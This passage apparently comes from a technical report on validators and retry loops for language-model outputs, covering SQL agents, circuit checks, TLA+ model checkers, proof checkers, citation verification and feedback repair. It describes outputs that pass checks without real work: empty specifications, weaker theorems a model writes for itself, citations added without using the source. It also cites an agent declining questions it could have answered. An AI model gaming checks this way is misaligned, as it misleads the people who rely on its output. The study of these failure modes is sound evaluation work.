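Lee (2026), in *Business Truth, not SQL Accuracy*, measured how much this achieves. Lee's agent answers business questions by writing queries in SQL, the standard database language, and checks each query before and after it runs. Static checks before the run confirm that the query only reads data, that its tables and columns exist and are still in use, and that it joins tables in permitted ways. Checks after the run confirm that the query applied the right period and the filters required by the company's definition of the metric, and that the result is neither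 empty nor impossible. The database connection is read-only and has a time limit, so a bad query does no damage.

Lee ran the checks on 140 queries known to be correct, and they rejected none, though with this sample size the true false-rejection rate could still be about 2%. Passing the checks was much weaker evidence that an answer was correct. During development, 14 of the 86 answers that passed (16%) were wrong, as were 8 of 24 on a second set of questions. The second sample is small, but even half its error rate would be too high for a report nobody checks.

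Both sets of checks also rely on the same metric definitions, so neither catches a mistake in a definition. Lee's model handled simple totals but tended to fail on queries that joined several tables. Such a query can use only real columns, run without errors and return a believable number, yet still combine the tables incorrectly.

On a final test of 80 questions, the agent gave 37 answers. Thirteen were wrong because the questions were ambiguous or had no answer in the data, and the agent should have asked for clarification or declined. All 24 answers to answerable questions were correct. A check on a query cannot find a fault in the question, so the agent has separate rules for questions, such as looking up business terms in the company's list of metrics. "Gross revenue" matches one metric, so the agent answers, while "revenue" matches two, so it asks for clarification. This caution also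 led the agent to decline 12 questions it could have answered. The databases were synthetic, and Lee found that some of the agent's rules had drawn on the final test questions. Lee removed those rules before the test, but the results are still weaker evidence than those of a clean test.

Hedayati Pirouzan compared a structural check with a simulator on 150 circuits written by GPT-4o mini. The structural check requires a circuit to have a ground connection, no short-circuited power source, and no unconnected component terminals.

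| | Simulator ran it | Simulator refused it |
|---|---|---|
| Passed the structural check | 117 | 7 |
| Failed the structural check | 16 | 10 |

33 circuits failed at least one check, and only 10 failed both. About 3 would have failed both by chance if the two kinds of failure were unrelated, and 17 would have failed both if the simulator had refused only circuits that the structural check also rejected.

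The 16 circuits that ran despite failing the structural check are more worrying than the seven that passed it but did not run, because 12 of the 16 contained exactly the requested components but had one terminal connected to nothing. For example, two equal resistors in series across 5 volts give 2.50 volts at the point between them. If the far end of the lower resistor is loose, the simulator reports 5.00 volts and no error, which is correct for the broken circuit. The seven opposite cases passed because the structural check counts the connections at each point but does not detect when capacitors block the direct current.

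A second check helps most when it catches errors that the first misses. Two checks with a pass ratio of 3.2 each have a combined ratio of about 10 if their results are independent among correct outputs and among wrong ones. Together, they raise accuracy from a base of 60% to 94%. If the second check rejects only what the first already rejects, accuracy stays at 83%.

The choice of check also determines what a loop improves. In a sample of 45 circuits, the system sent structural errors back to the model for repair. The number that passed the structural check rose from 18 to 38, while the number with the right components rose only from 30 to 32. In one case, the model fixed a loose connection by adding a resistor but short-circuited part of a temperature sensor. The repaired circuit passed the structural check but no longer ran in the simulator.

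A better model can make a check nearly redundant. When Hedayati Pirouzan ran the same requests through a stronger model, the structural check rejected none of the 150 circuits. The check still had the same gap, though, and passed one circuit with blocked current.

### Passes that test nothing

Sometimes an output passes because it contains nothing for the check to test. For example, an invoice with no items and a total of zero passes a check that the items add up to the total. Lee's agent rejects empty results for this reason.

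*TLA+-Bench* (Bisharat, Nazari and colleagues, 2026) counted these empty passes in a much more rigorous setting. TLA+ is a language for specifying how a system of interacting parts may behave. A program called a model checker visits every state that the specified system can reach and tests whether certain properties always hold. The study gave GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5 written descriptions of 100 systems and asked for a specification of each.

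Of the 300 specifications, 239 parsed and 30 passed the model checker. Claude Opus 4.5 did best, as 87% of its specifications parsed and 16% passed, compared with 89% and 4% for GPT-5. The model checker looks for names from a reference file that the models had not seen, and mismatched names caused 64% of the failures. When given the names, Claude Opus 4.5 passed 26% of the time. So the check rejects some specifications whose only fault may be a mismatched name, but parsing alone is still very weak evidence that a specification is right.

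Of the 30 specifications that passed, nine described a system that never leaves its starting state, and another nine satisfied only a rule about the types of the variables. Only the other 12 passed a real test of behavior. The reference file names each property to check, but the model's own specification defines it, so a model can pass with a system that does nothing or a property that is easy to satisfy. Of the 403 specifications in the reference material that come with a reference file, 112 name no property to check, so passing shows only that they run.

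Retrying until a check passes makes empty outputs more common among those accepted. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs are empty and always pass, while the other 90% attempt the task and pass one time in ten. Among accepted outputs, the empty ones then outnumber the rest by 10 to 9. A developer can look for this weakness by deleting a row or changing a digit in a correct output and seeing whether the check still accepts it.

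### Proof checkers

Proof checkers are the extreme case of a check on form. In a system such as Lean, a mathematical statement and its proof are both written in a formal language, and the program checks that every step follows from the axioms and earlier steps. If the statement is fixed, a wrong proof almost never passes, so the only drawback of retrying is the computing time it takes, even when the model rarely succeeds.

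A proof checker can confirm that a proof establishes a formal statement, but not that the statement matches what its author meant. In Lean, for instance, subtracting a larger natural number from a smaller one gives 0, because there are no negative natural numbers. So n − (n + 1) = 0 is a theorem for every natural number n, though most people would expect −1. A theorem whose assumptions contradict each other can also have a valid proof, but this too is an empty pass, because the theorem applies to nothing.

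Retrying is safe if a person writes the statement carefully and the model supplies only the proof. If the model writes both, easier statements will pass more often, and the loop may return a correct proof of a weaker statement than the problem requires. The same risk arises when a model writes both a program and its unit tests.

### What each check lets through

The right-hand column lists the errors to expect in a loop's accepted outputs.

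| Check | What it rules out | What still passes |
|---|---|---|
| Schema and types | Broken JSON, missing fields, text in place of a number | Any wrong value of the right type |
| Range | Impossible values and some errors of scale | A figure for another year or another company |
| Check digits | Most misread or invented numbers | A genuine number that belongs to someone else |
| Totals | Most single misreadings | A whole column from the wrong year; a total the model worked out itself |
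| Second record | Values that contradict the record | Mistakes that the record shares; values it doesn't contain |
| List of real options | Invented customers, columns or components | The wrong choice from the list |
| Running a query | Nonexistent tables and columns, faulty syntax | Wrong joins, wrong definitions, answers to questions that have none |
| Simulating a circuit | Circuits that the simulator cannot solve | A loose connection; a different circuit from the one requested |
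| Model checker | Any violation of the named properties in a state the system can reach | A system that does nothing; a property that demands very little |
| Proof checker | Invalid proofs | A valid proof of a statement that nobody meant |

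## Checking citations

Most answers have no independent record to compare against, but many have citations, which a program can partly check. It can test whether a claim has a citation, whether the citation's identifier leads to a real record, whether the title and authors match that record, and whether the quoted words occur in the source. None of these tests establishes that the source supports the claim; somebody has to read both to determine that.

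### Finding a citation

A program finds a citation by its format, such as a bracketed number or a link after a sentence. Deciding which sentences need one is harder. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable by Construction*, asked 14 models 222 questions about clinical guidelines and told them to attach a short, exact quotation to every claim. They used fixed rules to split the answers into sentences, but used a language model to identify which sentences made a clinical claim.

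The developer also has to decide how many claims a citation covers. If each citation covers only the claim just before it, 49.6% of GPT-4.1 mini's claims have a citation. The figure rises to 83.5% if a citation can cover the three claims before it, because this model tends to put all its citations at the end of an answer.

A rule that only requires a citation accepts any citation, and a model may be able to add one without using the source. In *How Do LLMs Cite?*, van Dort and Heuss (2026) gave Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, questions such as "What is the capital of Uganda?" along with a document that either contained the answer or was irrelevant. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant. The researchers then copied internal values from one run into the other to find which parts of the model affected whether it cited the document.

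One strong influence on whether the model cited a document was whether the name in the question also appeared in it. The model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences. When the researchers amplified the parts of the model that favored citing, by 20%, it supplied more than 90% of the citations it had wrongly left out, and its answers hardly changed. So in this model, citing is at least partly separate from producing the answer. The experiment covers one model and mainly single-fact questions, and larger models may work differently.

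### Looking up the identifier

The next check looks up the citation's identifier, such as a web address or a journal article's DOI, in a database to see whether a record exists. How useful this is depends on how often the model invents references. Xu, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *GHOSTCITE*, had 13 models generate 375,440 references across 40 areas of computer science. The best model invented 14% of its references, and the worst invented 95%.

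Agents that can search a database invent far fewer citations. *OpenBioRQ* (Jeong, 2026) put unsolved biomedical research questions to three open-weight models that could consult ten biomedical databases. Only about 35 of their 4,863 citations (0.7%) had a nonexistent identifier. The identifiers existed for 99.8% of DeepSeek-V4's citations and 99.6% of Qwen3.6's. The paper is inconsistent about GLM-5.1, giving a rate of 84.7% in the text but calling it "near-perfect" in a table caption. The 84.7% figure is more credible because the paper gives a confidence interval for it (78.2% to 89.5%) and explains that GLM-5.1 mostly invented registration numbers for clinical trials.

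A lookup can also reject real citations. Jeong's first count treated lookups that failed because of a rate limit as missing records, which overstated the number of invented citations more than tenfold. The corrected version distinguishes found, not found, and temporarily unavailable, and repeats the lookup if the result is temporarily unavailable. A retry loop needs the same distinction, especially because each retry sends more lookups and makes a rate limit more likely. It should also store the results, because otherwise the same citation may pass once and fail later, and the check is no longer a validator in the strict sense.

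Some websites block automated requests. In *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026) had AI tools search for 102 articles that mention the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern linked to severe storms in western Europe. The American Meteorological Society's website blocked one of the tools, Claude Code, which found none of the society's 11 articles, although they are free to read a year after publication. A validator blocked in the same way would reject all 11 as citations.

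An identifier that resolves may still belong to the wrong paper. In Jeong's opening example, a model reported that a COVID-19 vaccine was about 91% effective and cited a record in PubMed, the main index of medical research. The record exists, but it is for an ophthalmology study that never mentions a vaccine.

### Matching the title and authors

In the vaccine example, the efficacy figure was roughly right and the model named the right trial, but the identifier was wrong. A loop can catch this kind of error by requiring the model to write out the title and authors as well as the identifier, then comparing them with the record for that identifier. The title and identifier should point to the same paper, so an error in one usually shows up as a mismatch. Al Kalbani and colleagues found a similar case, a nonexistent article with the DOI of an unrelated paper, which would pass a lookup but fail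 this comparison.

The comparison has to tolerate small differences, because reference lists contain typos and abbreviations. Xu and colleagues' checker splits a reference into title, authors, year and venue. It searches for the title in stored results, then in academic databases, then on the web. If nothing matches, a language model splits the reference again, in case the first attempt garbled it. The checker accepts the reference if the best match has a title similarity above 0.9, so a long title can differ by a word or two.

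The checker compares only titles, because its purpose is to find references that don't exist. It therefore passes a real title with the wrong authors, and "Part 1" of a study cited in place of "Part 2".

An automated citation check raises many false alarms when invented references are rare. Xu and colleagues ran one on 2.2 million references in published computer science papers, and it flagged 2,530. Sixteen people spent about a month checking these by hand and confirmed 739 as invalid, or 29%. In a retry loop, a false alarm forces the model to find another source. Over many retries, this favors sources that are easy to find in databases over technical reports and older articles, regardless of which are better evidence.

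### Matching the quotation

If a citation includes a quotation, a program can search the source for the quoted words. This catches errors that the earlier checks miss. *Is this Citation on Point?* (Verma, 2026), a study of legal citations, reproduces an example from a court filing that cites a real case correctly but quotes a sentence that appears nowhere in the opinion.

The search needs some tolerance here as well. Zhang and colleagues ignored differences in capitals, spacing and styles of quotation mark. Otherwise, the check would have rejected about a third of Claude Haiku 4.5's genuine quotations. They also accepted a quotation with an ellipsis if its fragments occurred in the source in the right order, which carries some risk because a model could use an ellipsis to leave out the word "not".

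Current models copy text well. Al Kalbani and colleagues gave three tools all 102 articles and asked each for a database with one supporting quotation per article. A script then searched the articles for each quotation. All 100 quotations from Codex and all 101 from Claude Code matched the text word for word, as did 94 of the 101 from NotebookLM.

The same tools were much worse at judging what the articles were about. The benchmark, an expert review, had found that 84 of the articles mentioned the Spanish plume only in passing. Codex, whose quotations were perfect, classified 79% of these as substantial discussions, NotebookLM 77% and Claude Code 40%.

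Zhang and colleagues measured how often a genuine quotation does not fully support the claim it accompanies. They used a model to judge whether the quotations alone supported every point of a claim, and its judgments matched those of two human annotators in about 90% of a sample of 70. The table shows five of the 14 models, and each figure is a share of that model's claims.

| Model | Has a citation | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation fully supports the claim | Supported after a further search |
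|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 100.0% | 99.1% | 78.3% | 92.8% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0% | 100.0% | 73.5% | 92.2% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0% | 98.0% | 37.1% | 85.1% |
| Kimi K3 | 98.5% | 97.9% | 33.1% | 88.4% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 49.6% | 36.3% | 13.2% | 29.3% |

The first four models have almost the same share of genuine quotations, but their share of fully supported claims ranges from 33% to 78%. A loop that retried until every quotation matched would have rejected almost nothing from Claude Opus 5, and more than 60% of the model's claims would still have lacked full support.

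In most of these failures, the quotation supports part of the claim. Claude Opus 5 made 645 claims with a genuine quotation, which fully supported the claim in 244 cases, partly supported it in 399 and did not support it in two. One partly supported claim was that a patient should be told about taking low-dose aspirin from the 12th week of pregnancy to reduce the risk of preeclampsia. The quotation covered the aspirin, the dose and the purpose, but not the 12th week.

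A partly supported claim may still be correct. The researchers had a model search the guideline sections again for the missing evidence, and counted a claim as recovered only if the new quotation was also genuine. The last column of the table shows the results. Most of Claude Opus 5's claims had a basis in the guidelines, but the model had quoted too little of the supporting text. The conditions were favorable because GPT-4o mini wrote the questions from the guidelines and the researchers supplied the relevant sections in advance.

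A rule about form, such as a length limit, can make this problem worse. The original prompt asked for a short quotation. When the researchers asked instead for one that supported every point of the claim, the share of claims with genuine quotations that were fully supported rose by an average of 11.3 percentage points, and the quotations became about 27% longer. A 30-word limit, like the one in the company report example, rejects the longer quotations that are more likely to be sufficient.

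Limiting the length of claims would be more useful. Claude Opus 5's quotations fully supported 59% of its claims under 25 words, but only 28% of those of 35 words or more. Based on the published counts, a rule that rejected claims of 35 words or more would accept about 61% of the fully supported claims and 40% of the rest, a pass ratio of about 1.5. This would raise the share of claims with full support from 38% to 48%. The estimate assumes that replacement claims resemble the short ones the model already writes, which may not hold if the model just compresses a long claim.

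### Judging support

Jeong used two models, GLM-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.7, to judge whether each real citation supported its claim. Both read only the title and abstract of the cited record. The verdicts on full and partial support in this table come from GLM-5.1, which was also one of the models being evaluated.

| Model that wrote the citations | Real citations | Support the claim | Partly support it | Do not support it (GLM-5.1) | Do not support it (Claude Opus 4.7) |
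|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4 | 3,342 | 41.2% | 45.8% | 13.1% | 7.6% |
| Qwen3.6 | 1,210 | 29.8% | 49.9% | 20.2% | 13.0% |
| GLM-5.1 | 97 | 4.1% | 39.2% | 56.7% | 64.9% |

Even for DeepSeek-V4, whose cited identifiers almost all exist, fewer than half of the citations fully supported their claims. The figure for GLM-5.1 is imprecise because it is based on only 97 citations, four of which gave full support, but both judges agreed that its citations were the worst.

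The rates depend on the judge. Over all three models, GLM-5.1 classified 15.9% of real citations as not supporting their claims, and Claude Opus 4.7 classified 10.6% that way. One of the judges also rechecked 149 citations against the full text and got a rate of 16.1%, so using abstracts probably did not inflate the rate much. A person without medical training checked 50 citations, chosen to include many doubtful ones, and rejected six, compared with 18 for GLM-5.1 and 11 for Claude Opus 4.7. Either the models are too strict or the person was too willing to accept a paper because it was on the right topic. Jeong leaves this question to a future study with medical experts.

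Wu and colleagues (2025) had earlier found a similar gap in medical answers, using an automated check called SourceCheckup. According to Al Kalbani and colleagues' summary, the cited sources did not fully support between 50% and 90% of responses across seven models. Even for GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements had no support. The rate for whole responses is higher because a single unsupported statement is enough for a response to fail.

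A source can support a claim even when the claim is false or the evidence is weak. Several articles in the Spanish plume collection wrongly describe the plume as moist air, and one tool repeated the error and cited its sources correctly. *When fluency outpaces provenance*, an article on health misinformation, adds that a source may support a claim and still be inadequate for the reader's purpose because of its age, study design or the population it covers.

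### Models as citation checkers

No fixed rule can judge whether a cited text supports a statement, so developers often give the task to a second model. Verma's legal study tested 14 model configurations on this task, using real citations from American court opinions and legal briefs, with errors introduced into some of the citations. These artificial errors may differ from those a model makes when drafting.

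When the study replaced the cited case with an unrelated one, the models caught 93% to 100% of the errors. When it kept the case and changed only the page number, they caught 37% to 61% in court opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. The models tended to accept the wrong page because it usually comes from the same dispute and uses the same legal vocabulary. In about two-thirds of GPT-5's misses, its explanation cited an express statement that was not on the page.

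Many of these passages contained quotations. In 92% of the GPT-5 misses with a quotation, the quoted words were not on the cited page. A text search, which takes almost no compute, would have caught most of these misses.

Verma then told the models to check for quoted words and to require support from the specific page. Detection of wrong pages in court opinions rose by 10 to 28 percentage points, but the models also rejected more valid citations. Verma concludes that they became more skeptical in general, not more selective. However, the pass ratio is what matters for a blind retry loop, and the published rates imply that it rose for every model. For GPT-5.4 with extended reasoning, it rose from about 2.2 to 3.0. With a base accuracy of 60%, retrying would then give 82% accuracy, up from 76% under the earlier instructions. These ratios are approximate because the false alarm rates include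 valid citations that have no page number.

### What retrying adds

A rule can require every sentence to have a citation that resolves, with a retry whenever one doesn't. This helps a great deal if the model invents half its references, because retrying removes the invented ones, which can't support anything and send the reader looking for papers that don't exist.

The rule removes few citations when an agent searches a database. Rejecting every invented identifier in Jeong's study would have raised the share of fully supported citations by well under one percentage point. Even for GLM-5.1, the share would have risen only from about 3.5% to 4.1%.

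The rule can also reject the right answer. When no source exists, or the agent can't find one, the honest answer is "no source found". That answer always fails the check, while a citation to a real but irrelevant paper passes, so retrying selects against the honest answer.

In Jeong's main set of 1,969 questions, GLM-5.1 cited sources in only 3.9% of its answers, compared with 38.5% for DeepSeek-V4. A rule that required a citation would have rejected nearly all of GLM-5.1's answers and triggered retries. When GLM-5.1 did cite a real paper, the paper fully supported the claim about one time in 25. The experiment by van Dort and Heuss suggests that a retry could pass if the model added a citation and left the claim unchanged.

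There is little direct evidence on retrying against citation rules. Most of the studies above measured citations from a single attempt, so we have to infer the effect of retrying from their pass rates. An experiment with the DSPy programming framework did retry against citation rules, but it also included error messages in the prompt.

In *UTS at CheckThat! 2026*, Galat and Rizoiu (2026) tested something close to a retry loop in a competition to generate fact-checking articles. Their program copies a sentence from each evidence page and cites the page. It then uses a very small model, Llama 3.2 1B, to check whether the page supports the sentence. If the model rejects the sentence, the program tries the next one, and if every candidate fails, it keeps the original. On the test set, this raised the share of accepted citations from 33.5% to 37.3%.

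The gain is weak evidence of accuracy, because the competition scored citations with the same model and prompt. The sentences were also copied word for word from the pages, so nearly all should have passed. The many rejections must mostly come from errors by the judge or faults in reading the citations. A loop that retries against such a judge partly selects for sentences the judge happens to accept.

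The winning team had 67.1% of its citations accepted but cited only 56.3% of the evidence pages, while Galat and Rizoiu cited nearly all of them. Galat and Rizoiu suspect, but did not test, that the winner left out citations the judge would have refused. A strict "every sentence" rule removes the option of leaving out a doubtful citation.

### A funnel of 100 claims

To see how the checks combine, suppose a system prompts a model for 100 claims, each with an identifier, a title and a quotation. The source fully supports 55 claims, supports part of 20, and is real but irrelevant for 10. Another eight claims have invented references and two have no citation. For the last five, no source exists, and the output states this. If those five count as correct, the base accuracy is 60%. The numbers are invented, but their proportions are plausible given the studies above.

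| After this check | Fully supported | Partly supported | Irrelevant source | Invented reference | No citation | "No source found" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 100 |
| A citation is present | 55 | 20 | 10 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 93 |
| The identifier resolves | 54 | 20 | 10 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 86 |
| The title and authors match | 53 | 20 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 81 |
| The quotation is in the source | 50 | 18 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 72 |

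Two invented references pass the lookup because their identifiers happen to belong to other papers. The title check removes both and also catches two real papers cited under the wrong identifier. The quotation check removes half of the remaining irrelevant sources, assuming that a model often has to make up a quotation when the paper contains nothing suitable. Five supported claims fail a check because of gaps in the database, an abbreviated title and small changes in wording.

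Of the 72 claims that pass, 50 (69%) are fully supported. Together, the checks accept 83% of correct outputs and 55% of wrong ones, a pass ratio of about 1.5. They remove every invented reference but only two of the 20 partly supported claims.

Now suppose the loop retries the 28 failures until all of them pass. Five have no source, so each can pass only with a citation that doesn't support its claim. If the other 23 turn out like the first batch, they add 16 supported claims and seven unsupported ones. The system then returns 66 correct claims and 34 faulty ones, compared with 60 and 40 in the unchecked draft. Ten of the faulty claims in the draft had an invented reference or no citation at all, so a reader could have spotted them with a quick lookup. All 34 faulty claims in the final output have a real source, a matching title and a genuine quotation.

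Accepting "no source found" as a valid output improves the result to 71 correct and 29 faulty. The option needs supervision because a model can use it to avoid any difficult question, leaving the checks with nothing to test. A developer can track how often the model uses it and have a person search for a source in a sample of those cases.

### Making factual checks affordable

The best argument for the rule-based checks is that they reduce how much a person has to read. Without quotations, a reader verifying the draft's 93 cited claims would have to open 93 sources and find the relevant passage in each. After the checks, the reader compares each of 72 claims with a quotation of a sentence or two, and opens the source only for the 22 claims whose quotations don't fully support them.

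Checking a claim against its quotation can take much less reading than checking it against the full source. Claude Opus 5's quotations in the clinical study averaged 176 characters, while one of the guideline sections, on severe hypertension, runs to about 5,400. A team with time to read only a handful of sources in full might be able to check every claim this way. On this view, the rule-based checks are worth having even if they barely raise accuracy themselves, because they make it possible for a reader to compare each claim with its quotation, which does raise accuracy. The reader can also reject a claim because its quotation is insufficient, without first finding out whether the source supports it elsewhere, and leave the model to find a better passage. The recovery test by Zhang and colleagues suggests that this often works, since their search found the missing evidence for 92% of the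 Claude Opus 5 claims that went beyond their quotations.

The argument is strong when one passage can establish the claim, as with a dose, a date or a revenue figure. It is weaker when the claim depends on the rest of the source. A quoted sentence may really appear in a paper but describe a view that the paper goes on to reject, and an article that mentions the Spanish plume may not be about it. Some claims cannot rest on any short quotation from a single study. For example, one of Jeong's grading criteria expects an answer to acknowledge that no treatment aimed at the brain's waste-clearance system has entered a clinical trial for Alzheimer's disease, and verifying this requires a search of the trial registers.

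## Retrying with error messages

Unlike blind resampling, feedback repair gives the model information about which rule it broke, so its next attempt can address that rule. In the company report example, the first attempt had the right revenue and the right year but no closing brace. Blind resampling discards this answer and draws another, which may have the wrong year. A model given its own output and the parser's error can add the brace and keep everything else.

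A repaired output can also keep a wrong year from the rejected one, because the error message gives the model a reason to change only what the rule covers.

### Self-correction and outside signals

The method is related to research on whether a model can improve its answers by criticizing them. In *Self-Refine* (2023), Madaan and colleagues had a model write an answer, comment on it, and use the comments to rewrite it, without an outside check. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), Huang and colleagues found that models asked to correct their reasoning without outside information often did not improve and sometimes got worse. According to Handschuh and colleagues, Huang and colleagues traced the gains in earlier work to experiments that used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising.

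Using the answer key to choose which answers the model revises makes a large difference to the score, even if the model revises equally well either way. In an invented example, 60 of 100 answers are right, and a revision keeps 85% of right answers and corrects 15% of wrong ones. If the model revises all 100, 57 are right afterwards. If the experimenter checks the key and has the model revise only the wrong ones, 66 are right.

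Later work has mostly looked at feedback from outside the model. In a planning study by Kambhampati and colleagues (2024), which Handschuh and colleagues summarize, feedback from a reliable validator raised the share of plans that could be carried out from about 12% to 82% in one domain. Surveys of self-correction have concluded that its success depends heavily on the source of the feedback, and that unclear experimental protocols can exaggerate the gains, according to Kiecker, Reichmann and colleagues (2026), in *Is Three the Magic Number?*

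A validator's message is an outside signal because it comes from a program rather than the model's own judgement, but it carries information only about what the rule covers. For example, a parser's error can show that a brace is missing, but not whether a year in the output is correct.

### Blind resampling and repair on the same check

The arithmetic check on invoices shows how much the result of a retry depends on what the model does with the error message. In the earlier example, the check rejected 310 of the 1,000 outputs, and only 30 of those 310 were right. Blind resampling replaces the rejected outputs with answers that are right 83% of the time.

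In feedback repair, the model instead gets each rejected output back with a message that the line items do not add up to the total. It may reread the invoice and find the figure it misread, or it may change whichever figure makes the sum work. If it always did the latter, nearly all 310 repaired outputs would be wrong, including the 30 that were right and failed only because of a rounding difference. That would leave only the 570 right answers that passed at first, so accuracy would be about 57%, slightly lower than with no check. To match blind resampling, 83% of the repairs would have to be right.

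A missing brace is much safer to repair. If the model adds only the brace, accuracy is the same as with blind resampling, and the loop will often take fewer attempts.

### The DSPy experiment

*DSPy Assertions* (Singhvi, Shetty and colleagues, 2023) provided the clearest early measurement of both effects. DSPy is a Python framework for building programs out of several model calls, and the paper added a way to attach rules to a call's output. If an output breaks a rule, the framework adds the output and a message the developer wrote to the prompt, then repeats the call.

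The experiment used "suggestions", rules that do not stop the program. If the last retry still fails, the program logs a warning and continues with the output it has. Because the program still gives an answer when the checks fail, retries cannot raise the scores by filling in missing answers, as they did in the schema example.

The researchers tested GPT-3.5 Turbo on 500 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset whose questions need facts from more than one Wikipedia article. In one task, the model searched for passages and answered the question. In the other three, it wrote a longer answer with citations, a tweet containing the answer, or multiple-choice options for a quiz. The table compares the program with and without retries, and "not a rule" marks results that the loop did not check.

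| Task | What the figure measures | Checked by | Without retries | With retries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-step questions | Search queries follow the rules | Code | 66.2% | 88.0% |
| Multi-step questions | The answer is correct | Not a rule | 41.6% | 43.0% |
| Cited long answers | Cited passages support the text | Model call | 78.8% | 90.8% |
| Cited long answers | The relevant articles are cited | Not a rule | 52.1% | 57.8% |
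| Cited long answers | The correct answer is included | Not a rule | 60.2% | 60.4% |
| Tweets | No hashtags | Code | 19.8% | 67.6% |
| Tweets | Within 280 characters | Code | 99.6% | 96.6% |
| Tweets | The correct answer is included | Code | 46.0% | 41.0% |
| Tweets | Engaging | Model call | 32.2% | 36.4% |
| Tweets | Faithful to the sources | Model call | 79.0% | 70.4% |
| Quizzes | Valid JSON | Code | 37.6% | 98.8% |
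| Quizzes | The correct answer is among the options | Code | 34.8% | 76.6% |

For the multi-step questions, the rules required each of the model's search queries to be under 100 characters and differ from earlier queries. Retrying made many more queries follow the rules, but the number of correct answers rose only from 208 to 215 out of 500, which could be due to chance.

The cited answers had to pass two rules. Code checked that every one or two sentences had a citation, and a model call judged whether the cited passage supported the text before the citation. The 12-point rise in support is hard to interpret because a model call of the same kind also produced the score. The rise in relevant articles cited is better evidence that the citations improved, because it comes from comparing them with a key. However, only one more response in 500 contained the correct answer.

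With retries, the tweets got worse on two measures that matter more than hashtags. The number containing the correct answer fell by 25, and the share faithful to the sources fell by almost nine percentage points. Both scores also fell on a separate set of 300 questions, and on both sets when the researchers used a shorter prompt, so the declines are unlikely to be due to chance.

One rule required the tweet to include the correct answer. But the error message contained only a notice that the answer was missing, which is no help to a model that can't produce it. Singhvi and colleagues suggest that the rules also conflicted, so fixing one fault could bring back another. Faithfulness may have fallen for a simpler reason. In the program printed in the paper, the model call that judges faithfulness receives "N/A" in place of the retrieved passages. If the experiment ran the same code, the judge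 had no passages to compare the tweet with, and its messages could have led the model to rewrite sentences that were already faithful.

In one of the paper's examples, a tweet satisfies rules about style but gives the wrong answer. The question was which American car rental company belonged to a particular industry association. The model wrote a lively tweet, with no hashtags, about Enterprise, but the correct answer was Budget. This tweet came from a related setup with an optimized prompt.

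The quizzes improved most. Code checked that the options were valid JSON and included the correct answer, and a model call checked that the wrong options were plausible. Unlike in the tweet task, the model writing the quiz had the correct answer in its input, so it could copy the answer in after an error message about its absence. The large gain in correct content therefore came where a rule required that content and the input already contained it.

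Part of that gain also came from formatting, because a quiz apparently had to parse before the program could find the answer in it. Retries produced many more parseable quizzes, but on that reading, the share of these that included the answer fell from about 93% to 78%.

Worked examples in the prompt did better than error messages. With examples chosen by DSPy's optimizer and no retries, every quiz was valid JSON and 92.8% included the correct answer.

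### The message or the extra attempt

Singhvi and colleagues did not test retrying without error messages, so some of their gains may have come from the extra attempts rather than the messages. Two studies from 2026 directly compared retrying with and without the messages.

*FOL-Proof* (Clark and Katz, 2026) checks models' translations of English sentences into logical formulas. A sentence can have several permitted readings. For example, "Every student read a book" can mean that each student read some book or that they all read the same book. FOL-Proof derives the permitted readings from a hand-written grammar of English, and a solver then tests whether the model's formula is logically equivalent to any of them. This is close to a factual check, since it tests what the formula means. On 3,000 translations by small open models, its results agreed with the benchmark's reference translations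 99.7% of the time.

The researchers took 500 translations that the check had rejected and allowed up to three repair attempts on each, with different information in the prompt.

| Information in the retry prompt | Translations that then passed |
|---|---|
| None | 24 (4.8%) |
| A short diagnosis, such as a wrong quantifier or negation | 114 (22.8%) |
| The diagnosis and structural differences from permitted readings | 111 (22.2%) |
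| All of that, plus the permitted readings themselves | 313 (62.6%) |
| All of that, plus available counterexamples from the solver | 308 (61.6%) |

The diagnosis made a clear difference, but adding structural differences did not. Two versions of that prompt with essentially the same content gave 111 and 116 passes, so gaps of a few cases mean little. Blind retries may have scored low partly because the models wrote their original translations without randomness. If the retries used the same setting, they would have varied very little.

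The jump to 62.6% happened when the prompt contained formulas that would pass. This is closer to copying than to correcting, and more than a third of the cases still failed. A program that can derive a correct formula could also return it without asking the model again. The figure counts every formula that passes, and FOL-Proof occasionally accepts a reading that few speakers would intend, such as "no A is P" for "some A is not P".

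The second comparison found no clear benefit from error messages. In *Can Coding Agents Reproduce Official Statistics?* (2026), models wrote programs to reproduce figures from Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office. When a program failed, the loop either sent back diagnostics or drew a new program without them. All 20 programs repaired with diagnostics ran, and 14 (70%) gave exactly the right figures. Of the 15 redrawn without diagnostics, 13 ran and 10 (67%) gave exactly the right figures. The samples are too small to rule out a moderate difference, but the pattern fits the content of the messages, which helped the programs run, though six of the 20 repaired programs returned wrong figures.

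The two results are compatible. A diagnosis in FOL-Proof describes how the formula's meaning differs from the sentence's, so a model that acts on it corrects the content. But an error from a program that won't run may be unrelated to whether the program calculates the right statistic.

### Messages that hide the real fault

An error message can also name the wrong problem, as it did in about a third of the retries in Verma's study of schema failures. The most common failure was a code fence, a line of three backticks that marks the start or end of code in formatted text. A strict JSON parser fails at the first backtick, so the error message reports invalid JSON and nothing about the contents.

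A program can remove a fence without calling the model or changing the answer. But only 327 of the 681 fenced outputs (48.0%) passed after Verma removed the fence. Nearly all the others had a field that was too long. Of the 1,101 error messages sent during the study, 354 reported only a parsing error even though the data inside the fence also broke the schema.

Claude Haiku 4.5 put a code fence around all 475 of its first attempts, although the prompt forbade it. After one error message, 240 of the second attempts passed and 165 still had a fence. No later attempt had one, and all the remaining failures were about length. Eventually 451 of the 475 passed. The other 24 failed all four attempts, and in each case the field that was too long at the end had been too long from the start. For 23 of the 24, only one error message mentioned the length limit before the attempts ran out. Verma recommends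 removing the fence before validating, so that the first error message is about length, but did not test whether this helps.

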